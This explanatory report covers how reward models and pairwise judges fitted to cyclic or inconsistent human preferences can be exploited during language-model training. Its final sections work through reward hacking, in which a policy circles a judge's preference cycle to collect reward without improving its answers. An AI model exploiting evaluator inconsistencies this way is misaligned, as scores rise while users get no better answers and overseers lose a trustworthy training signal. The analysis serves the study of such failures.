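# How policies exploit reward models built on cyclic and inconsistent preferences

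## Preferences, reward models and what makes them inconsistent

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. These choices can be inconsistent. Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle, and a model writes a one-line answer (A), a slightly longer one (B), and one slightly longer again (C). A reader comparing A with B sees no difference in substance and picks A because it is shorter. The reader picks B over C for the same reason. But next to C, A seems to lack detail, so the reader picks C. Preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A is a preference cycle, and preferences that contain one are called intransitive.

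Each of the three choices is reasonable, but together they leave no best answer and no way to score the answers so that the preferred one in each pair always scores higher. This is a problem because the usual training methods convert comparisons into scores, then adjust the model until it writes high-scoring responses. If the judgments behind the scores conflict, the model may raise its score by exploiting the conflict instead of writing better. Whether it can depends on where the inconsistency lies, and therefore on how the training works.

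### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes it in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good responses written by people. Then they collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model. The language model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

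The comparisons come in several formats. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early use of the method on text, labelers picked the best of four responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, which cannot form a cycle because they all come from one ordered list. The ranking therefore does not show how the same person would have judged each pair separately. An AI model can also do the picking, as Lambert notes in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models.

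A scalar reward model is a learned function that gives one number to a prompt and response. To get from choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward for response A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability. If A has a reward of 2 and B has a reward of 1, the formula predicts that annotators prefer A 73% of the time. If C has a reward of 0, the formula predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time. Adding ten to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences.

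In practice, developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train it to minimize −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) across the data. In the example above, this loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B. A choice that contradicts the current scores therefore changes them more than one that agrees with them.

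The Bradley-Terry formula cannot represent a cycle. If r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) is above r(C), even if the annotators preferred C to A. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this limitation as the model imposing a total ordering on the responses. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry "a useful approximation."

The deeper justification for using a single number is a theorem John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If someone's preferences satisfy four conditions, including transitivity, one utility function represents them all. Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* that RLHF relies on this result even though essentially none of the conditions hold, because people's preferences drift, depend on framing, mix many qualities together and can be intransitive. This sweeping claim leaves open how often transitivity in particular fails, which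 can be counted.

Once the reward model exists, the policy should earn a high reward without straying too far from where it started. The objective is:

average reward − τ × KL(policy, reference)

The second term is the KL penalty. KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy's response probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Under this objective, the best policy's probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by e^(r/τ) and rescaled to sum to one. If the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 73% when τ is 1 and more than 99.99% when τ is 0.1.

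The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may drift far from the reference and exploit the reward model's weaknesses. OpenAI added it to InstructGPT's training to limit overoptimization, where the reward model's score keeps rising after true quality has started to fall. But the penalty depends only on the policy's distance from the reference, not on whether a high score is deserved.

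### Training on a pairwise judge

Instead of a reward model that gives each response a single score, some methods use a pairwise judge, a model that compares two responses and outputs which is better or the probability that one is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a learned pairwise judge can represent cyclic preferences, while a reward model cannot because it assigns one score to each response. This report uses "evaluator" for either kind of model where the difference does not matter.

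When a judge replaces the reward, there is no highest-scoring response because each response is judged only against another, so training becomes a contest between two policies. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies this idea to diffusion models, uses a single objective for both policies. One is trained to raise its win rate against the other, and the other is trained to lower that win rate, with a KL penalty on each for moving away from the reference. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can do better by changing alone.

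There are also practical reasons to compare responses instead of scoring them separately. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) trained models to write long answers, with a language model as judge. The average result was 38.98 when rewards came from scoring each answer separately and 46.25 when they came from comparing every pair, which took 28 judge calls per query. A tournament took 21 calls and scored 6.03 points higher than comparing every pair. Schemes like this convert each response's win record into a reward, so the same response can receive a higher or lower reward depending on which other responses the policy wrote with it.

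Sometimes the judge and the policy are the same model, so the judge changes whenever the policy does. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software-engineering agent makes several attempts at a task. The current policy then compares attempts that all passed or all failed the check, and marks each preference as slight, clear or strong.

### Where the inconsistency can sit

A single annotator can produce a cycle in the comparison data, as in the kettle example, and so can a lapse of attention. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) shows that a cycle can also arise when several people's labels are combined, even if each person's ranking is consistent. Developers can infer little about a reward model from cycles in its training labels. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to cyclic data still has no cycles, because it ranks responses by giving each one a single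 score.

A pairwise judge can give cyclic answers even if its training data contained no cycles. It judges each pair separately, so nothing forces its answers to be consistent across pairs. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a language model choosing whom to sacrifice. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

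The paper tested whether randomness in the models' answers could explain this, using a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any chooser that adds independent noise to one fixed set of scores obeys the condition. The models violated it significantly on every dataset, so asking the question more often would not remove the problem. These were general models stating their own choices, though, not judges trained to supply rewards. Among language models used as judges, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cycles with GPT-4-Turbo and more of them with the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both old models by now.

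A scalar reward model never ranks fixed inputs in a cycle, because its scores are numbers and numbers have an order. But it can give different scores to inputs that mean the same thing. *reWordBench* (2025) tests robustness by checking whether the score stays about the same when a prompt and response are rewritten without changing their meaning. Suppose answer A scores 2.0, answer B scores 1.5, and a paraphrase of A scores 1.0. These scores put the three texts in a consistent order, but if A and its paraphrase count as one answer, that answer is both better and worse than B. This is a contradiction between scores, not a cycle. The same thing happens when one answer gets different scores after two wordings of the same question.

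Both failures are forms of incoherence, meaning that no single consistent ranking or scoring could produce the judgments. A model is also incoherent when the scores it gives two responses separately conflict with its judgment when comparing them. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts cases where a language model scores one response 4 and another 3, but prefers the second or calls a tie when it sees them together. It counts circular preferences separately, using a broader definition than the one above that includes preferring A to B and B to C but calling A and C a tie. Rates of "intransitivity" may therefore differ between papers, even for the same judge.

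### When the context changes the answer

Context dependence means that the preference between two responses changes because of wording, order or the other options shown. Order is the easiest to test. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) showed judges the same two answers twice, swapping their positions, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the judge picked the same position both times. GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset, and GPT-4o-mini on 78.7% in another. Other models were much more consistent.

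Preferences can also change with the wider setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked models to choose between countries, among other things, in different deployment contexts. The choices differed significantly in 37% of the pairs of contexts. Broad orderings stayed the same while fine-grained ones changed, which suggests that preferences are inconsistent mainly when the options are close. People also show a "decoy" effect, in which adding a clearly worse third option changes which of the other two they pick. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward, while human preferences keep drifting over time.

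Context dependence can make preferences look cyclic when they are not. For example, if a judge always picks the first response it is shown, and it sees A then B, B then C, and C then A, its recorded choices form a cycle even though they don't depend on what the responses say. An audit that shows each pair in only one order cannot distinguish this from a real cycle.

### Money pumps and Dutch books

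Philosophers have long described how another party can profit from someone's inconsistent preferences. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with a professor in 1955 who holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, each time for more prestige at slightly less pay, but prefers C to A because C pays much more. The professor therefore pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A, ending up with the original contract and $60 less.

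That is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to someone with cyclic preferences but together are certain to leave them worse off. Critics reply that a professor who looks ahead, or sticks to a plan, would refuse. Gustafsson's next example follows the same pattern as the kettle answers. A coffee drinker cannot taste one extra lump of sugar, and so prefers to go without it, but can taste two extra lumps and wants them.

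A Dutch book does something similar with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a set of bets, each fair by someone's own stated probabilities, that together guarantee a loss. The encyclopedia's shortest example is a person who is 51% sure that a statement is true and 51% sure that it is false. This person will pay 51 cents for each of two bets, one that returns $1 if the statement is true and one that returns $1 if it is false. Exactly one bet pays out, so the person spends $1.02, gets $1 back, and loses 2 cents.

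Language models state inconsistent probabilities. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models how likely a stock's return was to fall in various ranges. In one especially bad case, the model gave 0.4000 for one range, 0.3833 for the range next to it, and 0.8167 for the two combined, though the first two add up to 0.7833. Someone betting at those odds could buy a third of a unit on each small range, sell a third of a unit on the combined range, and make about 0.011 whatever the stock did. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate, as when a forecaster is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

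Cyclic preferences and incoherent probabilities can occur separately in a pairwise judge that outputs probabilities. If a judge gives the first response a 60% chance of being better in either order, it puts 60% on A and 60% on B, which permits a Dutch book just as the two 51% beliefs do. Another judge might give a 67% chance that A is better than B, that B is better than C and that C is better than A. Its preferences form a cycle, but its probabilities are coherent and may quite accurately describe a divided group of annotators.

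In language model training, the evaluator is in the professor's position, because its judgments are inconsistent, and the policy is in the dean's, because it gains from them in reward. The policy doesn't have to plan this, since each training update makes high-scoring responses more likely. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) describes how optimization can systematically favor the responses that a learned preference model overvalues, and so amplify the model's errors instead of averaging them out. This applies to errors of every kind, including inconsistent judgments. The analogy is loose because an evaluator, unlike the professor, has no money to lose. If the policy does gain reward this way, the people harmed are those who wanted better answers, because the scores rise without the answers improving.

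## Theory: what happens when a reward is fitted to cyclic preferences

Before a policy can exploit inconsistent preferences, training has to turn them into rewards. The simplest case has three equally large groups of annotators. One group ranks three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but 2/3 of the annotators prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and 2/3 prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, a cycle in majority preferences when no individual's ranking contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in the 1780s.

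No scalar reward can agree with all three majorities, because scores cannot form a cycle. The percentages show how large the conflict is. The log-odds of a preference are the natural logarithm of the probability for it divided by the probability against it, and under the Bradley-Terry model they equal the difference in reward. A majority of 2/3 has log-odds of ln 2, or about 0.69, so a reward that fitted all three comparisons would need:

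r(A) − r(B) = ln 2

r(B) − r(C) = ln 2

r(C) − r(A) = ln 2

Adding the three lines gives zero on the left, because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, but 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, on the right. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses this contradiction as its opening example.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives the general rule that, if the compared pairs connect all the responses and no preference is unanimous, a Bradley-Terry reward can reproduce the percentages exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop. When the sums are zero, we can construct this reward by setting one response's reward to zero and adding the log-odds from pair to pair to get the others, because every path to a response then gives it the same reward.

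This is a strict condition, and preferences can fail it without forming a cycle. If 73% of annotators prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, each preference has log-odds of about 1. These add up to 2, so a reward can fit exactly only if about 88% prefer A to C. If only 80% do, no reward fits all three percentages, even though the responses still have a clear order.

### The ranking part and the cyclic part

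The Hodge decomposition splits any set of log-odds into a ranking part, which consists of differences between scores, and a cyclic part, which runs around loops and cannot be produced by any scores. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) traces it to work by Jiang and colleagues in 2011 and to an equivalent version by Saari. The two parts are orthogonal, meaning that their squared sizes add up to the squared size of the whole, so the cyclic share of the preferences is well defined.

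With three responses and equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the cyclic part on each pair is the sum of the log-odds around the loop, divided by three. Whatever remains is the ranking part. For the three groups, the log-odds are ln 2 on each pair and sum to 3 ln 2, so the cyclic part is also ln 2 on each pair. The ranking part is therefore zero, which means the groups' preferences are entirely cyclic.

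Most sets of preferences mix a ranking part with a cyclic part. Singh and Davidov work with numerical margins instead of log-odds, but the algebra is the same. Suppose A beats B by 2, B beats C by 2, and A beats C by 1. The loop sum is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so the cyclic part is 1 on each pair. Subtracting it leaves a perfect ranking in which A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 2. The original preferences have a cyclic part but no preference cycle, since A still beats both B and C. With this ranking part, increasing the cyclic part creates a cycle only once it exceeds 2. The example violates strong stochastic transitivity because A beats C by less than it beats B. Language models' choices also violated this condition when researchers tested them.

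Preferences can be cyclic in more ways as the number of responses grows. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so describing how strongly people prefer one response to the other in every pair takes 45 numbers. Reward scores account for only nine independent numbers, and the other 36 describe the cyclic part of the preferences. Those 36 could all be close to zero in practice, but the way developers collect comparisons doesn't guarantee it.

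### The pairs that developers collect decide the winner

Developers fit a Bradley-Terry reward even when no exact fit exists, and the training loss always has a minimum. At that minimum, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, so if developers collect all three pairs equally often, it wins half overall. The three rewards are therefore equal, and the model predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, although one response actually wins 67% of the time.

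Equal rewards are a reasonable answer to a three-way tie, but they make the model's predictions less accurate. Its loss is 0.693 per comparison, while a model that predicted the true percentages would have a loss of 0.637. Xing shows that when the log-odds are small, this gap is about one-eighth of the average squared cyclic part. Here the formula gives 0.060 and the true gap is 0.057.

The trouble starts when developers leave a pair out. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the same three groups with comparisons of A with B and B with C, but none of A with C. Now the loop is open and an exact fit exists. A leads B by ln 2 and B leads C by ln 2, so A leads C by 2 ln 2, and the model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C. In fact a third do. (Pásztor and colleagues write that "all annotators" prefer A to B and B to C, but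 their own table shows only majorities.) Leaving out a different pair puts a different response on top:

| Pairs collected | r(A) | r(B) | r(C) | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 | None missing | |
| A–B and B–C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | A over C: 80% | 33% |
| B–C and A–C | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | B over A: 80% | 33% |
| A–C and A–B | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | C over B: 80% | 33% |

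Developers could not detect the problem from the training loss, because each of these rewards fits the collected pairs perfectly. Held-out comparisons would not help either if they covered the same two pairs.

A still gets the highest reward if A–C comparisons are included but are slightly rarer than the other two kinds. If they are slightly more common, C does. When there are half as many A–C comparisons as there are of each other kind, the model predicts that about 58% prefer A to C. Xing's general result is that for small log-odds, the fit amounts to weighted least squares, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The weights determine how the error from the cyclic part is divided among the pairs, and therefore which option gets the highest reward.

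In practice, the weights depend on the model that wrote the responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* notes that a reward model's score implicitly compares a response with the others in the training data, so the same annotators would produce a different reward if a different policy had written the responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses a more exact version of this point: if both responses in each pair come independently from the same source, the fitted rewards rank responses by their average win rate against that source, known in voting theory as the Borda score.

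Small changes in the annotator population can also change which response gets the highest reward. Suppose the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of annotators, and annotators compare every pair equally often. A's average win rate against the other two is 50.5%, so A gets the highest reward. If one annotator in a hundred moves from the first group to the second, B gets the highest reward instead. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* has a similar example, in which a policy that maximizes reward switches abruptly from one response to another as the relative sizes of the groups cross the point where they are equal.

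### From the fitted reward to the policy

With no A–C comparisons, the rewards for A, B and C are 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0. Suppose the reference model gives each response a probability of 1/3 and the KL coefficient τ is 0.5. The best policy's probabilities are then proportional to e^(r/0.5), which is 16 for A, 4 for B and 1 for C. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 16/21, 4/21 and 1/21.

The average reward rises from 0.69 under the reference model to 1.19 under the new policy, and all of the gain comes from the missing comparison. Annotators like the new policy no better than the reference model. Each response beats one rival 2/3 of the time, loses to the other 2/3 of the time and ties with itself, so any mixture of the three wins exactly 50% of the time against the reference model.

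A policy that always writes C, the response with the lowest reward, would beat the trained one:

(16/21 × 2/3) + (4/21 × 1/3) + (1/21 × 1/2) ≈ 0.60

A stronger KL penalty makes the policy lose to "always C" less often. With τ at 1, it loses 55% of the time. With almost no penalty, it always writes A and loses 67% of the time.

A is not a bad answer, since a third of the annotators like it best and any single response would lose to some other one by the same margin. The mistake is that the reward model ranks the responses clearly when the annotators as a group have no ranking, and the policy acts on that ranking. A fixed scalar reward does limit the damage, because the policy gains nothing by going round the cycle again, whereas a pairwise judge might reward it for doing so.

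### How likely Condorcet cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no exact ties, a reward can put responses in the majority's order if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. This is much easier than matching the percentages. Without a cycle, the majorities rank the responses from best to worst, and any scores that decrease in that order give a suitable reward. They also prove that a set of responses with a longer cycle always contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

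Cycles are uncommon among three responses. There are six possible rankings, and when Liu and colleagues drew the share of annotators holding each one at random, about 6% of the mixes were cyclic. With more responses, a cycle somewhere becomes almost certain. If at least three annotators each draw a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where n is the number of responses and c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. (Dong and colleagues attribute the effect to a growing number of annotators, but the theorem is about a growing number of responses.)

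A rough calculation shows where the exponential comes from. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is 5.6% if they rank at random. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, each with its own 5.6% chance, so the probability of at least one cycle is more than 43%. With 300 responses, it is more than 99%.

How much this matters for real training depends on what "at random" means. Liu and colleagues prove the result for two kinds of random ranking. In the first, every order is equally likely. The second is the Luce model, in which each response has a weight and annotators tend to rank responses with larger weights higher. The weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are, so the theorem doesn't cover cases where a few responses are vastly better than the rest.

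Both kinds of ranking also fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Under the Luce model, the chance that a newly hired annotator prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is what Bradley-Terry assumes. A scalar reward would therefore describe the whole population perfectly, and the cycles exist only in the majority votes of the particular panel the developers hired. The three groups are a more serious problem, because hiring more annotators in the same proportions never removes their cycle. The theorem is good evidence that small panels produce cyclic majorities, but it doesn't show that large populations do.

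Preferences can also contain a cycle and still have an overall winner, a response that beats every other. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with 51% to 53% of the vote. A policy that always writes the fourth response avoids the cycle. Under random rankings, though, an overall winner also becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. With three annotators, the probability that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

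### Cyclic preferences from uneven attention

Annotators don't have to disagree for their preferences to have a cyclic part. Xing studies a different cause, which is that some differences between responses are easier to notice than others. In the model,

log-odds = default + attention × difference in value

The value of a response is what the annotator would think of it after considering everything relevant. Attention is a nonnegative number that can vary from pair to pair. The default is any leaning unrelated to value, such as a habit of picking the first response shown. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the log-odds are proportional to the differences in value, and a Bradley-Terry reward fits. If attention varies, the loop sums are generally not zero.

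Xing's example has responses A, B and C with values of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators pay little attention to the differences between A and the other two, but they notice at once that B is better than C. In one version, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. Every majority is correct. But if developers collect all the pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts B above A, because A wins 60% of its comparisons on average while B wins 64%, helped by its large margin over C. More data would not help, since these are the true percentages.

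The preferences here have a cyclic part but don't form a cycle. In this model, uneven attention alone can never create a cycle, because it can weaken a preference but not reverse it. A full cycle also requires defaults, as with the reader of the kettle answers, who chose the shorter one when two seemed equally good.

The model also raises a problem that would remain even if developers gave up scalar rewards. When annotators split 50–50 on a pair, the two responses may be close in value, or they may differ greatly in a way nobody noticed. Xing proves that the percentages alone are not enough to separate value, attention and defaults, because for any set of values, some set of defaults would have produced the same data. Even when the amount of attention is known and there are no defaults, halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed to tell which response is better.

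Xing measured the cyclic part of real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. After removing ties and rarely compared pairs, 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models remained. The cyclic share was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average and more than 3.5% only one time in twenty, so some of the cyclic part is probably real. But 4.2% is small next to the 100% in the three-group example. The data also combine votes from many people and prompts, which can produce cycles without any lapse of attention, and Xing does not claim that attention is the cause.

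### Whether a richer reward model helps

The examples so far treat a reward model as a list of scores, one for each response. A real reward model first turns the prompt and response into numbers, called a representation or embedding, and computes the reward from those. Two responses with the same representation always get the same reward. Dong and colleagues study how this affects preference cycles.

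If the representation cannot distinguish A from C, the reward model has to predict a tie between them, although 2/3 of the annotators prefer C. Treating A and C as the same response also hides the cycle, because A beats B 2/3 of the time and C beats B 1/3 of the time, which averages to a tie. A finer representation that separates A from C restores the cycle, which the reward model cannot fit.

Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss above that of a model that knows the true percentages, is exactly the sum of two terms. The embedding loss comes from merging responses that annotators distinguish. The agreement cost comes from rewards that do not match the preferences still visible after the merging. The proof holds even if annotators have completely different tastes, as long as each one chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model.

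The analysis also assumes that a larger representation only adds distinctions and that differences in reward stay within certain limits. Under these assumptions, the embedding loss falls as the representation grows, while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays the same. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the two terms moved in opposite directions, and their total was often lowest for a medium-sized representation.

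Coarser reward models are not necessarily better. A finer representation can produce every reward that a coarser one can, by ignoring the extra distinctions, so its total loss cannot be higher given unlimited data, a perfect fit and no limits on the reward. In the three-response example, the total loss is the same for both because the best reward gives all three responses the same score. If the total loss is lowest at an intermediate level of detail, there must be another cause, such as imperfect fitting or limits on the reward. The safer conclusion is that a larger reward model may predict choices better overall but will not remove a cycle or the loss that comes from it.

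### What users can lose

Prediction errors matter only if they lead to worse answers, so Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users. In their model, each user gets a utility between 0 and 1 from each response and compares responses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model, in which the log-odds of preferring one response to another are β times the difference in utility. A higher β therefore means more decisive users. The distortion of a training method is the highest average utility that any permitted policy can achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces. Gölz and colleagues take the worst case over all populations and assume unlimited comparisons.

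Without a limit on KL divergence, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β when β is large, and at most:

((β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)))²

For Nash learning, which trains on pairwise preferences directly, the distortion is the same expression without the square, or about β/2. No method can guarantee a lower distortion if each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues give an example in which users pick the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, which makes β about 4.6. Nash learning then has a distortion of 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. The guarantee for RLHF at the same β is about 18%.

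Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons show which response people prefer but little about how strongly they prefer it. A few users may gain a great deal from a response that everyone else finds slightly worse than the alternatives, and that gain may not show up in a vote even when there is no cycle.

When a KL limit restricts how far the policy may move from the reference model, RLHF's worst-case distortion is much higher and grows exponentially with β. The proof again depends on which pairs the developers collected. Nearly every comparison involves a response C, so the reward model is accurate about C at the expense of the difference between A and B. But the reference model almost never writes C, and the KL limit stops the policy from learning to. The policy therefore has to choose between A and B, where the reward is wrong. If the two responses in each pair are not drawn independently,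 RLHF's distortion has no upper limit for any value of β.

These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires a large mismatch between the responses annotators compare and those the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match. Their result gives more reason to monitor that mismatch than to expect losses this large.

### When the other options change the choice

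Everything above assumes that annotators see two responses at a time. When they pick the best from a longer list, developers usually extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the probability of choosing a response is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r over the whole list. This formula assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two responses doesn't depend on what else is on the list.

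Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, argue that preferences between texts violate this assumption because many texts are nearly equivalent. In their example, a model has to guess someone's favorite pet, and half of all people prefer dogs. If the options are "dog" and "cat," each gets half the choices, so the two have equal rewards. If "feline" is added, the formula gives each option a third. But dog lovers have no reason to change their minds, so "dog" should keep its half, while "cat" and "feline" get a quarter each.

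Fitting a reward to choices from lists can give the less popular kind of response the higher reward. Suppose 60% of annotators like one kind of response and 40% like another, and each list contains two responses of the popular kind and one of the other. The two popular responses split their vote and get 30% each, while the remaining response gets 40%. The fitted reward is therefore higher for the less popular kind, by ln(4/3) or about 0.29. If annotators had compared one response of each kind, the popular kind would have come out ahead by ln(3/2), or about 0.41. The reversal happens even though every annotator's preferences are consistent and free of cycles, because the reward model's formula doesn't allow for duplicates.

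Xu and colleagues prove a general version for lists drawn from the reference model and a population of two types, each indifferent between responses of the kind it likes. With pairs, the reward favors the kind that most people prefer, as it should. With lists of four and a reference model that produces the popular kind 80% of the time, the reward favors the other kind unless more than 66% of people prefer the popular one. If the reference model produces the popular kind 90% of the time, the threshold rises to 71%. The more often the reference model produces popular responses, the more they compete with each other, and the more training pushes the policy away from them.

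They also tested this on a small language model trained as a reward model, using the single prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 supplied short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions that favored informative answers 70% of the time. When trained on pairs, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of tests. When trained on lists with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, it did so in less than 50%, although the simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. With only one prompt and simulated annotators, this is more a demonstration than a measurement, but the theory does predict the drop. An early experiment with RLHF on text had people choose the best of four responses, so the four-answer format is plausible.

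Comparing only two responses at a time protects the standard method, but not every alternative. Some methods use the policy's own probabilities as the scores. Suppose 60% of people prefer an idea that has 10 possible wordings, and 40% prefer one that has 100. Comparisons between single wordings train the policy to make each wording of the popular idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other. Because the less popular idea has ten times as many wordings, it gets 87% of the policy's output. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favor long responses, because there are more ways to word them.

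## Theory: when an optimizer can profit from a cycle

To get $60 from a professor with cyclic preferences, the dean had to offer one trade after another, price each trade separately, and keep every payment. A policy can exploit an evaluator this way only if training rewards it similarly, and often training doesn't. To see the difference, we can keep the three groups of annotators, with 2/3 majorities for A over B, B over C and C over A, and change only how the policy earns its reward.

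### One score for one answer

In standard RLHF, the policy writes a response and the reward model scores it once, so the policy has no chance to exchange one response for another. Even if the policy could revise its response and collect the change in score each time, going from A to C to B and back to A would gain nothing, because the changes around a loop add up to zero. The most the policy can do is move to the highest-scoring response and stay there, so any harm comes from the reward model ranking responses wrongly.

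Contradictory scores have the same limit. If an answer scores 1.0 and a paraphrase of it scores 2.0, the policy gains a point by switching to the paraphrase, but it can do so only once, because switching back loses the point. This isn't a money pump, because the total gain can never exceed the gap between the highest and lowest scores. That gap may still be large, and a policy that pursues it may write very bad answers.

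### Payment for each revision

Now suppose the policy revises its answer several times, and a pairwise judge compares each new version with the previous one. The reward for each revision is the judge's probability that the new version is better, minus 1/2, so an unchanged answer gets zero reward. Suppose also that the judge's probabilities match the annotators' percentages exactly.

| Revision | Probability that the new answer is better | Payment |
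|---|---|---|
| A to C | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| C to B | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| B to A | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Whole loop | | 1/2 |

After three revisions, the policy has earned a total reward of 1/2 and the answer is A again, so thirty revisions earn 5. This is a literal money pump, even though the judge predicts annotators' preferences without error. The policy doesn't need to plan, because each step of the loop is also the one with the highest immediate reward. Experiments would have to show whether real policies find such loops.

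Circling can also keep the policy away from a better answer. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer a response D to each of the others. Moving to D earns 0.4, and staying there earns nothing more. If the policy has exactly ten revisions and weights their rewards equally, it does best by going round the loop for nine revisions and moving to D on the tenth, for a total of 1.9. The user still gets D, but the first nine revisions are wasted.

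The result is worse if there is no fixed end. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ (gamma) for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, circling forever yields a discounted total of (1/6)/(1 − 0.9), or about 1.67, so the policy never moves to D. It would even leave D if it started there, because the move gives a reward of −0.4 and the circling that follows adds 1.5.

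A KL penalty slows the circling but doesn't stop it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to keep the current answer or to switch to either of the other two, and the penalty applies at every revision. With τ at 0.5, the best policy takes the profitable step 45% of the time and the opposite step 23% of the time. With τ at 0.1, it takes the profitable step 82% of the time and the opposite step 3% of the time.

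Under this payment rule, a loop can be profitable even without a preference cycle. Bradley-Terry rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C give win rates of 73% for A over B and for B over C, and 88% for A over C. Going from C to B to A earns 0.23 twice, and dropping from A back to C loses 0.38, so the loop earns 0.08. The one large drop loses less than the two small climbs earn because probabilities cannot exceed 1. This time the policy must value the future, because it has to accept a loss before it can climb again. The loop is worth repeating only if γ is above about 0.88.

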